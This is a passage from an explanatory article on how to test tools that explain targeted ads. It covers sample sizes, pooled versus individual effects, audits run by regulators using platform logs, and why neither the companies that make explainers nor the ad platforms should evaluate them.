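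These figures are also optimistic because one person's slots are not independent. Platforms often show someone the same ad several times, and a person who saw many fishing ads on Monday will probably see more on Tuesday.

### From "you" to "people like you"

Pooling users makes the numbers manageable. If every slot were independent, 77 people with 50 slots each would be enough for one condition. To allow for similar slots from the same person, statisticians multiply the required sample by

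1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of slots per person and ρ measures how alike one person's slots are, from 0 (no more alike than slots from different people) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.05, which is only an assumption, 50 slots per person raises the requirement to about 13,200 slots from 264 people. Watching the same people for longer helps only up to a point. The test would always need at least 190 or so in each condition.

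A study of that size is realistic. Zeng, McAmis and colleagues measured the web ads shown to 286 people, though even that panel would be too small if the testers split it in two. The testers would need fewer people if each person took part in both conditions, in random order, because lasting differences between people would cancel out. But the effects of the first condition might carry over into the second.

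A result pooled across users shows an average effect, which may not hold for each user. Suppose visiting a fishing website raises the average share of fishing ads from 2% to 3%. The visit may have raised everyone's share by one point, or it may have raised the share from 2% to 12% for one person in ten and done nothing for the rest. The pooled averages are the same in both cases, but in the second, "your visit led to more fishing ads" would be false for 90% of the people who read it. The explainer could truthfully say only that such visits lead to more fishing ads, on average, for people like the user.

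Even if the visit raised everyone's share by one point, we could conclude from the experiment only that at least a third of the fishing ads people saw afterwards appeared because of it. An explainer that told a user it was 90% confident the visit caused a particular ad would be going well beyond this evidence.

Testers can make "people like you" more specific by analysing smaller groups, such as women under 30 who like fishing. But each group needs its own sample of several thousand slots, and even in the smallest groups, members will still differ from one another.

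### What each check can validate

The checks answer different parts of "Why am I seeing this?"

| Check | What the platform inferred about the user | What the advertiser asked for | Why this ad won this slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people or AI judges | No | No | No |
| Planted and placebo ads | No | Yes, for the testers' own ads | No |
| Randomly changing users' behaviour | No | No | Only the average effect over many slots |
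| Data the user requests from the platform | Yes, if the data is complete | Rarely | No |
| Auction logs and a rerun of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing a user's behaviour and watching which ads follow does not reveal what the platform inferred. If visits to a pram shop lead to more ads for nappies, the platform may have labelled the visitors as parents, or it may have learned that people who visit that shop click on those ads. Asking the platform for the personal data it holds could show whether the label exists.

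Only the platform's records can show why one ad beat another, but a regulator with access to those records could score an outside explainer without publishing them. The regulator would pick ad slots at random, collect the explainer's answers, have each auction rerun with the suggested cause removed, and release only the overall score. It would also have to limit the number of attempts, since a developer who could get unlimited scores could adjust the explainer until it did well on that set of slots. Cryptographic proofs might help show that the platform had used the right model in the reruns.

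### Who should run the test

The company that makes an explainer should not also evaluate it. User satisfaction is easy to measure and good for sales, but a company can raise it by writing longer or more flattering explanations without making them more accurate. For example, one 30-year-old in Eslami and colleagues' study didn't mind that Facebook had wrongly labeled her a "baby boomer", because she took it to mean that she seemed mature and businesslike.

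A company that sells privacy tools may have the opposite incentive, because customers have more reason to keep paying if every ad seems sinister. Honest developers can have trouble too. Ur described a browser extension that his students built to show people what trackers might have inferred from the pages they visited. The students had no access to the ad companies' data, so they built their own inference system as "a plausible representation of what might be happening". That description is fair, but a company selling a similar tool might be tempted to omit that its inferences are only plausible.

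Some makers of AI products also have an interest in advertising. In *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, Rijo (2026) reports that an audit found no such option in the other 15. In *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, Rijo (2026) reports that the research institute IMDEA also found that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after users rejected cookies. If a user asks one of those chatbots about an ad and the chatbot titles the conversation "Why am I seeing debt relief ads?", that title could reach a tracker. A test of explainers should therefore record where they send users' questions as well as whether their answers are right.

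Platforms are no better placed to run the test. The Intercept (2018) reported on an experiment in which people saw explanations alongside targeted ads, without having to look for a button. The ads became less effective when the explanations revealed tracking across websites. A platform may therefore lose money by disclosing the practices users most object to. A lecture from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, calls for standards against explanations designed to influence consumers' behaviour or win acceptance for a service.

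A university or consumer organisation could run the planted ads and the behaviour experiments, and a regulator could handle any tests that need the platform's logs. Companies that make explainers could pay into a common fund, as long as the payments did not depend on the results. The testers should publish their scoring rules beforehand and report every attempt, so that a company could not enter ten versions and advertise only the best score. The test ads and accounts would have to stay secret until testing ended, because a platform that recognised them could treat them differently. The tests would also have to be repeated, because findings about live platforms go out of date quickly.
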